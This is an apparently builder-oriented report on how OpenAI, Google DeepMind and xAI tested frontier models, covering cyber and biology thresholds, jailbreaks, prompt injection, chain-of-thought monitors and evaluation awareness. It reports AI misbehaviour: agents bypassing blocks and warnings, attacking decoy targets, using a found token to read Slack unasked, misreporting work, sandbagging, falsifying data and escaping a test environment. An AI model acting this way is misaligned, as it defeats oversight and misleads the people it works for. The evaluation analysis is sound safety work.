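None of these benchmarks corresponds exactly to the threshold, so OpenAI also tested Astra on real, widely used software in a laboratory. Security experts monitored safety and checked the results, but they couldn't offer ideas or steer the research. Astra could run up to 64 subagents at once. It built a working attack on a browser in 29 hours, but the experts then found that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also took less than 12 hours to find a way for an ordinary user to gain higher privileges on a hardened operating system.

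Irregular's results were less clear. Astra found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, while OpenAI's account of its own expert tests describes one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI had to judge whether Astra would succeed against other targets. It was probably right to choose the higher rating when unsure, because that caused some delay and inconvenience for users, while underrating the model could have done much more harm.

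### What the rating required

The framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even if only OpenAI's staff will use it. OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints (saved versions of the model) and tightened access to them. It began monitoring all of Astra's tool use and alerting staff who could stop a job. Astra also had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before most employees could use it as a coding agent. OpenAI paused work that didn't meet these rules.

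These steps followed the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the attack, and did not restart its large reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

Before release, OpenAI had to conclude that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm from two sources, malicious users and the model acting without authorisation. To guard against malicious users, it trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Without its outer safeguards, Astra resisted 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks in one test, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The prompts came from programs designed to defeat earlier GPT models, which puts GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage. However, half came from a program that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. Four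 private firms then attacked Astra with its safeguards on and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

To guard against unauthorised actions, OpenAI added a monitor that reads the agent's chain of thought and checks its actions while it works. If the monitor detects something serious, it can pause or end the task. A person using ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may be able to review what happened and resume the task, but a task running through the API stops.

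How much of this protection a builder gets depends on which interface it uses. OpenAI doesn't apply the monitor to its Chat Completions interface, where Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time. On the Responses interface, the monitor can pause an agent only if it can link the agent's requests into one conversation. If it can't link them, it can still send an alert. Enterprise customers can have these alerts sent to their own security teams. Because of its data-retention commitments, OpenAI can't always explain in detail why an agent was stopped. Builders can also attach an identifier to each end user, which lets OpenAI restrict an abusive user without restricting the builder.

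OpenAI warns that the monitor may miss misaligned behaviour, or catch it only after it has caused damage. A bank would still need its own limits on what the agent can do to an account.

### Biology and AI research

Astra's High rating for biology is precautionary. The model scored above OpenAI's threshold on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge. On one of those three, the Virology Capabilities Test, it scored 56%, above a threshold of 31%, which is about the level of an expert at the 80th percentile.

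Astra declined many of the biology questions. To avoid underestimating the model, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. On 60 questions about practical knowledge usually gained only through experience, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, past the threshold of 80%. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, excludes refused questions instead. Its virology score for Astra was 57.8%, compared with 63% under OpenAI's method. Virology scores from different developers may therefore not be comparable if the developers treat refusals differently.

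For the Critical level, OpenAI now has four tests of skills related to designing new biological agents. They use experimental data, much of it unpublished, so the model is less likely to have memorised the answers. In one, the model receives measurements for about half the mutations of a human protein and predicts the rest. A perfect score is 1 and the threshold is 0.60. Astra scored 0.40 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.30. Astra also scored below the thresholds on the other three tests. OpenAI concedes that the thresholds were difficult to set and that it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

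OpenAI also retired an older test in which the model had to identify the one protein out of five that would bind to a target. The model wasn't supposed to know that only one would bind, but some interim checkpoints inferred it from the name of a setting in the test environment. Astra itself scored 0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. It seems unlikely that the newer model knows less biology, but OpenAI doesn't explain its lower score.

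To assess AI self-improvement, OpenAI tests the skills used to build new models. One test uses 41 real bugs from its own experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78%, which is below the threshold for High. In other tests, the model has to write fast code for OpenAI's own hardware, speed up the training of a small language model, improve an existing model within five hours, and compete in 72 machine-learning contests. OpenAI notes that making a small model train faster doesn't show that Astra could run the training of a frontier model.

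### Respecting limits

OpenAI ran its tests of restraint without the safeguards that surround the released model. One test starts after Auto-review, a second model that checks risky commands in Codex, has blocked an agent's action and told the agent not to try anything similar. The agent may stop or look for a safer way to do the job. It fails if it tries much the same thing again or exploits a badly configured setting to get past the block. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs, mostly by trying again, and Astra failed in none.

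In another test, the agent encounters a warning in its working environment, such as a message that it has no access to a file. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around these warnings in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built this test and the Auto-review test after it had finished training Astra, so Astra couldn't have trained on either one. Most of the warning scenarios were low-stakes, but an agent that tries to get around about one warning in five still needs access controls that it can't bypass through persuasion or code.

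OpenAI also gave the models extremely difficult hacking tasks and planted an easier decoy target in the surrounding infrastructure, outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort. Astra left it alone in every run and solved the assigned task in 1.3% of them.

The most useful of these tests for builders may be the one set in realistic office software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. OpenAI ran it with and without a confirmation policy, which is instructions on when the agent should stop and ask the user. The table shows the share of runs with each unwanted outcome.

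| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

These tasks were adversarial, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower. OpenAI's own users get the confirmation policy by default. The bank could write a similar policy with little effort, and the results suggest that it would prevent some unauthorised payments. The confirmation policy did not reduce Astra's data leaks, so the bank would also have to limit which records the agent can open.

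### Honesty about its work

The coding deception test uses programming tasks that OpenAI selected because they tend to elicit deception. Graders check the model's final report for false claims, for instance that it ran a check, had access to a tool, or is still working in the background. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made such claims four times as often as Astra.

In the simpler broken search tool test, the model gets a task that would normally need a search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if it doesn't disclose this in its final answer. In the original card, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was ten times Astra's. After updating the test later in September, OpenAI reported rates of 77.8% for Sol and 1.6% for Astra, a ratio of nearly fifty. Astra does far better on both versions, but the size of its lead evidently depends heavily on the details of the test.

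OpenAI ran both honesty tests without the standard instructions it uses in its own products to discourage this kind of deception. Companies that build on its models write their own instructions, so their agents may behave more like the tested model than like ChatGPT.

### The simulation on internal Codex tasks

The tests described so far use situations that OpenAI invented to provoke bad behaviour, so they can't show how often it would occur in ordinary work. To estimate that, OpenAI simulated what would have happened if its own staff had been using Astra.

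OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that employees had previously given to Codex. For each one, it removed the final turn of the conversation and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new one. Another language model simulated the tools and could run code in a reconstruction of the employee's workspace. A monitor graded each result for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or turning off a monitoring system. Severity 4 covers behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

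Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 (0.063% of tasks), and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (0.135%). Neither received any at severity 4. Flags at severity 1 or 2 were also less common for Astra, at 13.6% compared with 19.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra searched more for login credentials. In one case, an employee asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a running service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages as that service, without asking for permission.

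To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI asked a model to tell the original runs from the simulated ones. The model mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. The rate would be 50% if the two were indistinguishable, so the simulation was good but not perfect. OpenAI regards the results mainly as evidence about its own use of Astra, because outside customers give Astra different work.

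OpenAI judged misalignment by reading the models' chains of thought, but it reports elsewhere in the card that Astra's are shorter and more often omit evidence of misbehaviour. Some of the 53% reduction in serious flags could therefore come from Astra writing down less of its reasoning. The severe cases should be easier to spot without the reasoning because they involve visible actions, such as changing a deployment script to get past a safeguard. The simulation also covers only one turn per task, so it can't capture an agent that gradually strays from its task over many turns.

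### Prompt injection

OpenAI tests resistance to prompt injection with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23%. The attacks therefore succeeded about eighteen times as often against Sol (3.77%) as against Astra (0.21%).

OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so Astra may be especially good at resisting this attacker. The security company Gray Swan ran a test based on 1,810 attacks from its public competitions, and the result was less reassuring. OpenAI reports that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed at least once 8.5% of the time against Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A criminal can send the bank's agent as many messages as the bank will accept, so the figure for repeated attempts is the better guide to the bank's risk.

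On 29 September, OpenAI added results for dots, its always-on agents built on Astra. In 100 runs, it sent each dot 500 emails, 166 of them malicious, and saw no successful attack. Another test gave a dot a first task, then five or ten related ones, then a final task. The dot's authority often changed from one task to the next without anyone telling it. Testers found moderate breaches of that authority in 8.6% of samples with five tasks in between and 19.7% with ten, but no severe breaches. OpenAI could learn this only by testing a finished agent over a long series of tasks, and a builder with a similar product would need to do the same.

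### What a low score still proves

Astra often recognised that it was in a test. In the Codex simulation, its chain of thought showed this awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found the same awareness in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. OpenAI also tested whether Astra could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without being caught. Astra usually succeeded when instructed to sandbag and hide it. OpenAI writes that if the model tried this without being instructed to, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

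This doesn't undermine high scores on capability tests, because a model can't fake an exploit that works, so the Critical cyber rating stands. But OpenAI also relied on low scores when it placed Astra below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement, and those scores rule out greater ability only if the model performed as well as it could.

Some evidence suggests Astra was trying. On most of the Critical biology tests, it scored close to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was much worse at concealing deliberate failure in one of OpenAI's comparisons. The helpful-only version of Astra also did about as well as the ordinary one. If Astra was sandbagging, it would have had to hold back by similar amounts across different tests and versions. OpenAI also found that Astra couldn't hide its reasoning from monitors when a task required that reasoning, so an elaborate scheme would probably leave traces.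 But deliberately getting a question wrong takes much less planning, and the monitors did worst in that case.

In behavioural tests, good behaviour is weaker evidence than bad behaviour, because a model might behave well only while it thinks someone is watching. In one of Apollo's simulations, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo still concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because the model was often aware of being tested and there was little time for testing. Such awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. After Astra attacked outside targets in a simulation, the UK AI Security Institute said that the model may have realised the targets weren't real.

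OpenAI replies in its *Safety overview* (2026) and the card that the worrying results come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. Without that instruction, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also says that monitors with access to a model's actions caught nearly all the sabotage in its tests, even when the chain of thought revealed little.

It is fair to distinguish what Astra can do from what it tends to do, and nothing in the card shows Astra sandbagging on its own initiative. But in one experiment, Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning after testers merely mentioned that a monitor would read it. The argument from good behaviour is also partly circular, because OpenAI's evidence for that behaviour comes from the kind of test that is less reliable when a model recognises it is being tested. An online critique, *GPT-6 Astra the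 system card alignment and what comes next*, goes further, arguing that some of the apparently better-aligned behaviour may be a warning sign.

To try to separate the two explanations, OpenAI excluded every simulated Codex task in which either model had written that it suspected a test. Astra still received about 57% fewer severity 3 flags. This is the best evidence in the card that Astra's improvement is real, but it isn't conclusive, because the filter misses any suspicion that a model doesn't write down.

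So Astra's low scores are some evidence, but they need support from sources that don't depend on the model's cooperation, such as records of real use and further training designed to bring out hidden ability. OpenAI agrees that it needs methods beyond reading the chain of thought and is looking into monitoring the model's internal activity. It also promises not to let monitorability decline further beyond a certain limit, which it doesn't specify, unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

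### The corrections of 9 September

Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the alignment section of the card. It specified which tests it had built after training and said it hadn't created training exercises to match the decoy test, although it had penalised cheating in other tasks. It also added a warning that finding no failures in a test doesn't establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

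OpenAI rewrote its account of "metagaming", its term for a model reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. OpenAI now stresses that it can measure this only when it appears in the chain of thought. It reserves the term "oversight gaming" for cases where the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. OpenAI also removed a chart that it considered confusing and added examples of reasoning that its monitor flagged.

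The revisions did not change the main results, but they do affect how much confidence a reader should place in them. The revised card's introduction now includes the caveat that evaluation awareness limits the alignment results. The shorter *Safety overview* makes the same claim of better alignment without that caveat. Busy builders are more likely to read the overview, and any that downloaded the card on launch day would have missed the changes.

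### GPT-6.2 Astra

In November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, a rating GPT-6 Astra had fallen short of two months earlier. The new rating means OpenAI has a model that could noticeably speed up the development of its successors. Such ratings are based on tests of research work, such as debugging experiments and training models, so this one is little help in predicting whether a bank's agent will behave well.

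GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more evaluation awareness, which further weakens the evidence from its behavioural tests, and it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Such a report can mislead without saying anything false, so a test that looks only for false claims could miss it. Builders can partly protect themselves by checking the finished work as well as the agent's account of it.

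Outside biology testers disagreed about GPT-6.2 Astra, and a builder has no means of settling a dispute of that kind.

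## How Google DeepMind tested Gemini 4

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, about four weeks after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents Google's model as a tool for coding, office work and cyber defence. Google gave it first to vetted security teams because a model that can find software flaws on its own could also help an attacker.

After its tests, Google couldn't rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the company's critical levels for hacking and biological weapons. It also couldn't rule out that the model was nearing the point where it might evade human oversight.

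### Who tests and who decides

Google DeepMind's content-safety tests check, among other things, whether the model produces child sexual abuse material, how it handles health questions, and how often it hallucinates (makes up facts). *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, reports that Argon did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on forbidden content and health, and that hallucinations fell by more than two thirds. According to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 15% for Argon, the lowest among leading models, compared with 54% for GPT-6 Astra.

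Internal and external red teams attacked Argon's safeguards against cyber and CBRN misuse before the broad release, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). Argon's model card states that the red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", a phrase that does not specify the thresholds or the results for companies building on the model.

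Google DeepMind separately tests for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm. These tests follow Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also governs the release decision. If a model has reached one of the framework's levels, Google can release it to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable.

Google doesn't say which committee or executive decides on a release, so an outsider who thinks it released a model too early can't tell who was responsible. The framework's governance section is a single paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk calls that section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgment. Anthropic and OpenAI are more specific about who decides.

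### The framework in force

Google published the current version, 3.1, on 17 April 2026. It didn't issue a press release, but Google DeepMind added a note to its September 2025 post about version 3.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025).

The framework's main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels. To set one, Google identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. The April revision added Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. It also merged misalignment with machine-learning research and recommended stronger protection of model weights against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Harmful manipulation was already in version 3.0.

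| Area | Critical level | Tracked level |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps the same people enough to create a material risk of significant harm |
| Cyber | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a reasonable consequence | None |
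| Machine-learning research, acceleration | Its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | None |
| Machine-learning research, automation | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | None |
| Stealth and situational awareness | None | Understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out its significantly undermining human control |

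Misalignment therefore has a tracked level but no critical level of its own. Google expects the risk to become severe when a model can also speed up or take over AI research. In the misuse areas, "additional" harm means harm beyond what people could cause without generative AI. OpenAI uses a similar baseline for biology.

Google uses what it calls early warning evaluations to measure how close a model is to a critical level. It sets an alert threshold slightly below each level, in case a model improves past the level before the next full assessment.

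When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google analyses the risk and prepares a response plan, usually centred on added protections. If Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, the response may include changing the threshold. That's reasonable when a test has turned out to be too easy, but Google could also do it to avoid acting on an unwelcome result, so it should publish each change with its reasons.

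Google runs a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release. For later versions, it checks whether capabilities have changed enough to require another assessment. The framework makes an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers. Argon's first release was restricted to particular security teams, so it might have qualified for this exception. However, Google planned to give those teams a version without cyber guardrails, which is low-risk only if the vetting works.

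Google requires deployment safeguards for the misuse levels only when it releases a model outside the company. Its rules for machine-learning research and stealth also cover high-risk internal uses, such as having the model build security infrastructure. OpenAI's Critical rating has no exemption for internal use.

### How much risk Google accepts

A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case. For misuse, Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what other public models can do. If a competitor's equally capable model has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk.

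This makes sense for one release, because withholding a model does little good if an attacker can easily get the same help elsewhere. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful company sets the standard for the rest. Google acknowledges in the framework that some protections do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them.

### What Google concluded about Argon

In a passage thezvi quotes, Google writes that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" three levels: the critical levels for cyber and for biological information risks, and the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. "Unmitigated" means without safeguards. Google says it added protections in response.

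The word "approaching" is unhelpful here because a model approaching a critical level may or may not have reached the alert threshold. The framework prescribes one response at the alert threshold and another at the critical level. thezvi takes the statement to mean that Argon may have crossed important thresholds.

Google was clearer about Gemini 3.1 Pro in February. That model had reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*. The Decoder reported that an older model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, may have reached the CBRN alert threshold in 2025. Neither result shows which alert thresholds Argon reached.

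For CBRN weapons, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers assessments against both the critical and the tracked level, additional fixed question sets, and tests by outsiders. Like OpenAI with Astra, Google also considered whether Argon recognised the tests or deliberately underperformed on them.

Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in AI research. It said AI was automating some parts of the work but humans remained involved. Both could be true even if researchers now write code several times faster, because they may still have to wait for computing power or for experiments to finish.

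Google allows itself to judge a model's AI research ability partly by its own progress, because it doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into AI research. Tests for weapons need a safety margin, since an attacker might work harder than Google's testers to bring out a model's abilities. Google's reasoning seems fair, but its acceleration level, like Anthropic's threshold of a sustained doubling, gives poor early warning.

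Google's labels also differ from those of other developers. Its automation level requires a model to do the work of a whole team, while OpenAI's High rating for self-improvement originally required a model only to act as a capable assistant to each researcher. A model that OpenAI rates High and one that Google places below its automation level may therefore be equally good at research.

### A hacking test without source code

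One of Argon's cyber tests came from Wiz, Google's cloud-security subsidiary. In this black-box penetration test, the model probes live web systems without seeing their source code. It first maps the attack surface (the parts of a system that an intruder could reach), then looks for vulnerabilities, and finally has to produce proof-of-concept evidence that they are real. Help Net Security reports that Argon beat Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a specialised security model that Google offers to vetted users, at all three stages.

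The test is more realistic than an exam about hacking, because the model has to explore an unfamiliar system and support its claims with evidence. But an attacker who has proved that a flaw exists may still have to move through the network, avoid detection and cause harm. Argon beat Flash Cyber, so Google's models have improved, but this result doesn't show how close Argon is to the critical level, which concerns severe harm.

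Google also has an internal test of how well models find vulnerabilities in complex codebases in 20 programming languages. On CWE-bench v1, which tests fixing vulnerabilities, Argon scored 68%, the same as GPT-6 Astra and xAI's Grok 4.7 and one point more than Claude Opus 5.5, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*. OpenAI rates Astra Critical for cybersecurity, but the tie is weak evidence that Argon deserves the same rating, because a model that is good at repairing flaws may not be equally good at exploiting them.

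Google tested the safeguards separately from Argon's capabilities. The safety report evaluates the safeguards' coverage of cyber and CBRN misuse and their resistance to jailbreaks. Companies that build on the model need both results, because a classifier could be very hard to fool on one kind of attack and miss another entirely.

### Manipulation

Google treats harmful manipulation as a misuse capability, meaning that someone might deliberately use a persuasive model to cause large-scale harm. It calls the critical level exploratory because research in this area is at an early stage.

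To reach this level, a model must substantially and systematically change both people's beliefs and their behaviour in specific high-stakes settings, over the course of their interactions with it, and the result must be additional expected harm on a severe scale. A study could measure whether people change their minds after a conversation, or even what they do next. Severe harm is much harder to test because an experimenter can't let a model cause it, so someone has to estimate how much harm a change seen in a small study would cause across a population.

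Anthropic's influence-campaign test measures a different ability, because a model that can run hundreds of fake accounts might still be poor at changing the mind of the person it is talking to.

The Argon report devotes about eleven pages to Google's assessment of this level and about two to the corresponding cyber assessment. The extra length may reflect how new the subject is, but it doesn't make the evidence stronger. Outsiders tested for manipulation too. Google did not include manipulation among the levels Argon might be approaching.

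### Stealth and situational awareness

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* describes 16 tests of the same two abilities that Google's tracked level for stealth covers. A model would need these abilities to scheme, which means to covertly pursue a goal of its own. Five tests measure whether the model can reason about oversight and get around it. The other eleven measure whether it can reason about itself, its environment and its deployment in order to achieve something.

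To hide a change to a company's software, an agent would have to discover that a log records changes, work out who reads the log, and make the change without raising an alarm. Discovering the log takes situational awareness and avoiding the alarm takes stealth, so an agent that lacks either would probably get caught.

The paper uses these tests to support a safety case based on inability. If a model fails them, its developer can argue that it is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming in real use. The developer doesn't need to know whether the model has bad intentions. The frontier models the researchers tested showed no concerning level of either ability.

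Google can't make that argument as confidently for Argon, because it can't rule out that the model is approaching the stealth level. It therefore has to rely more on how Argon tends to behave and on whether Google's controls would catch misbehaviour. The safety report includes an alignment assessment of cheating and overreach, and a broader assessment of the risk of losing control. Google also monitors Argon's reasoning and actions, and stops the model when necessary.

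thezvi finds that evaluation awareness is much higher in Argon, with mixed evidence on how much it affects the results. In one passage of reasoning he quotes, Argon refuses to tamper with a compiler because doing so would make it a famous example of deceptive AI in a research paper. Refusing was the right choice, but this concern would give Argon less reason to refuse if it didn't expect anyone to write about the tampering.

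Argon's chain of thought is readable by default, and Google considers monitoring that reasoning one of its most effective techniques. Argon can often defeat this monitoring when it has an incentive to, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. OpenAI found something similar with Astra.

To keep the chain of thought useful, Google avoids training Argon directly against its monitors. A model penalized whenever a monitor catches it might learn to make its reasoning look more innocent while behaving just as badly. Google also hardens its training environments, which became more pressing after The Wall Street Journal reported in September that Gemini models had escaped a test environment and broken into three companies.

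### The short document and the long one

Google DeepMind publishes full evaluation results in its safety reports and summarises them in its model cards. Argon's card is 14 pages long and its safety report is 217.

A busy developer will probably start with the model card. It covers the model's training, intended uses and benchmark scores, and summarises the safety results. The limitations it lists are general, such as hallucinations, along with occasional slowdowns and timeouts. None of this would help the bank decide which account records its agent should be allowed to open.

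Google says Argon resisted prompt injection attacks "in most test scenarios" and did significantly better than Gemini 3.8 Flash on all tests. The details are in the sixth section of the long report. The bank would learn more from a success rate for repeated attacks, which OpenAI gave for Astra.

In the long report, thezvi found the account of Google's defences vague, because Google treats the details as trade secrets, and he often couldn't tell what a score meant. He also noticed that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some tests and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, choosing whichever made Argon look better, most clearly on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A builder thinking of switching from 3.8 Flash needs a comparison with that model on every test.

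Cards for minor versions are harder to use because Google leaves some of the information in earlier cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the 3.6 Flash card for acceptable usage and more on known limitations. A builder that keeps up with new versions therefore has to keep the old cards too. Google updated these two just over three weeks apart.

In the framework, Google doesn't promise to tell builders anything directly. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google aims to inform the appropriate government authorities. It may also consider telling other outside organisations, but the framework doesn't mention customers.

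### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without even a short model card, and it still had not published one on 9 April, when Fortune (2025) reported the omission. Critics said Google had broken promises it made at a White House meeting in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google replied that a report was coming.

When Google did publish a model card, an AI governance expert called it meagre and worrying. According to Fortune, Google said it would release a fuller report "once per model family". The expert warned that versions specialised for coding or cybersecurity, for example, might then have no published results of their own, even though further training can markedly change a model's behaviour. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, includes the same policy, and Google later published a technical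 report on the 2.5 models.

In July, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rated Google's reporting on biological and chemical tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed. It rated Anthropic's reporting on Claude 4 Opus as highly detailed. DeepSeek had reported no such tests for its R1 model.

Google has improved its practice since then. In November 2025 it published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro and a separate report on the tests for severe risks, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The Argon report also covers safeguards, trusted access and alignment.

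Google DeepMind's list, *Model cards*, dates the Gemini 4 Argon card 13 October, 13 days after Google announced the model's release to security teams. Anthropic and OpenAI published their cards for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on the day of release. Google's delay mattered less to most builders, because it planned to give API customers access later than the security teams. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published on the same day as the card, sets out Google's approach to the model's safety.

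The dates in the list are only a rough guide to when builders first had the information, because they show Google's latest update to each card. Gemini 2.5 Pro's entry, for instance, is dated 27 June 2025, weeks after the preview card. The newest entry is from 5 November 2026, and the list has no card for Gemini 4 Neon, the family's November model. Argon's results can't be assumed to apply to Neon, since models in the same family may differ in their abilities and weaknesses.

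## How xAI tested the Grok models

xAI released Grok 4.7 on 21 September 2026. The company said the model had set records on two tests of how well models block dangerous requests, one in biology and one in cybersecurity (Deutscher, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, 2026). xAI had built the cybersecurity test itself. Its next model, Grok 4.8, was still in training on 10 November (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, 2026).

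SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so some sources from that year refer to xAI as SpaceX or SpaceXAI. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* identifies SpaceXAI as a trading name of XAI LLC.

xAI says little about who does its safety work. On its *Trust & Safety* page, it states that it actively hires safety researchers, but it names none. Its frameworks mention "risk owners" who are responsible for particular risks, also without names. Anthropic and OpenAI at least identify the officer or group that reviews a model's results.

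### Grok 4 and the late model card

Musk introduced Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 in a livestream that focused on its benchmark scores, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). Eight days later, xAI still hadn't published a safety report. Nolan (2025) wrote in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI claimed to have tested the model internally. Google had been late to publish its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring, but xAI seemed to have skipped publishing one altogether.

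xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) came out on 20 August, six weeks after the model. For its refusal test, xAI wrote requests that showed clear criminal intent and translated them into several languages, for a total of thousands of queries. A second model judged whether Grok had refused. xAI then repeated the test with jailbreaks, placing them either in the user's message or in the system message, where a builder puts its standing instructions.

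Microsoft, which sells access to Grok 4 through its Azure cloud, ran its own tests. On its catalogue page, it warns customers that it found the model "less aligned" than other models it had evaluated and offered through Azure, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. A bank choosing between models would find this more useful than most of what developers publish, because the same tester compared several companies' models.

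### Two numerical limits

xAI (2025) published its Risk Management Framework on the same day as the Grok 4 card. It had circulated a *Draft Risk Management Framework* (2025) in February. The August version set two criteria for deploying a system:

- an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted biology and chemistry queries
- a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on a benchmark called MASK.

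The restricted queries come from an internal set that xAI developed with SecureBio, the non-profit that later tested GPT-6 Astra. xAI also worked with SecureBio and others to identify five critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon: planning an attack, getting around supply controls, obtaining listed pathogens or chemicals, understanding what makes a pathogen spread or kill, and carrying out the laboratory methods. Filters scan conversations for these topics and return a short refusal when one comes up.

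MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) separates lying from error by comparing what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. Suppose a model says, when asked neutrally, that a company recalled a product. If it denies the recall after being told to protect the company's reputation, it has lied. A model that wrongly believes there was no recall, and says so both times, is mistaken but hasn't lied. A badly informed model can therefore score well on MASK.

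xAI (2025) kept both limits when it updated the document on 30 December and renamed it the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. The version that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June contains neither number and doesn't mention MASK. xAI now promises to release a model only if its risks are "acceptable", and says it reviews "risk tiers" for each kind of risk, but it doesn't define the tiers. It may still use numerical limits internally. The Future of Life Institute's complaint that frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds certainly applies to this one.

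The June version goes further in other respects. It covers CBRN weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. xAI commits to a full assessment of its frontier models at least once a year, and says it may run smaller evaluations after events such as a model update or a serious incident. The company may also reserve some capabilities for trusted parties.

xAI has changed its view of hacking too. In December, it cited outside tests as evidence that its models were less capable than a human professional, and it relied on the models' basic refusal training. In June, it wrote that frontier models working as agents could already give attackers meaningful help, and it added filters and monitoring to its list of protections.

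### What a pass establishes

Under the limit of 1 in 20, a determined person could still have a good chance of getting an answer by repeatedly rewording a blocked question. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 14 attempts would be slightly better than even. Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that catches one wording will probably catch similar ones. But an attacker can learn from each refusal, and the framework doesn't require the limit to hold against jailbreaks.

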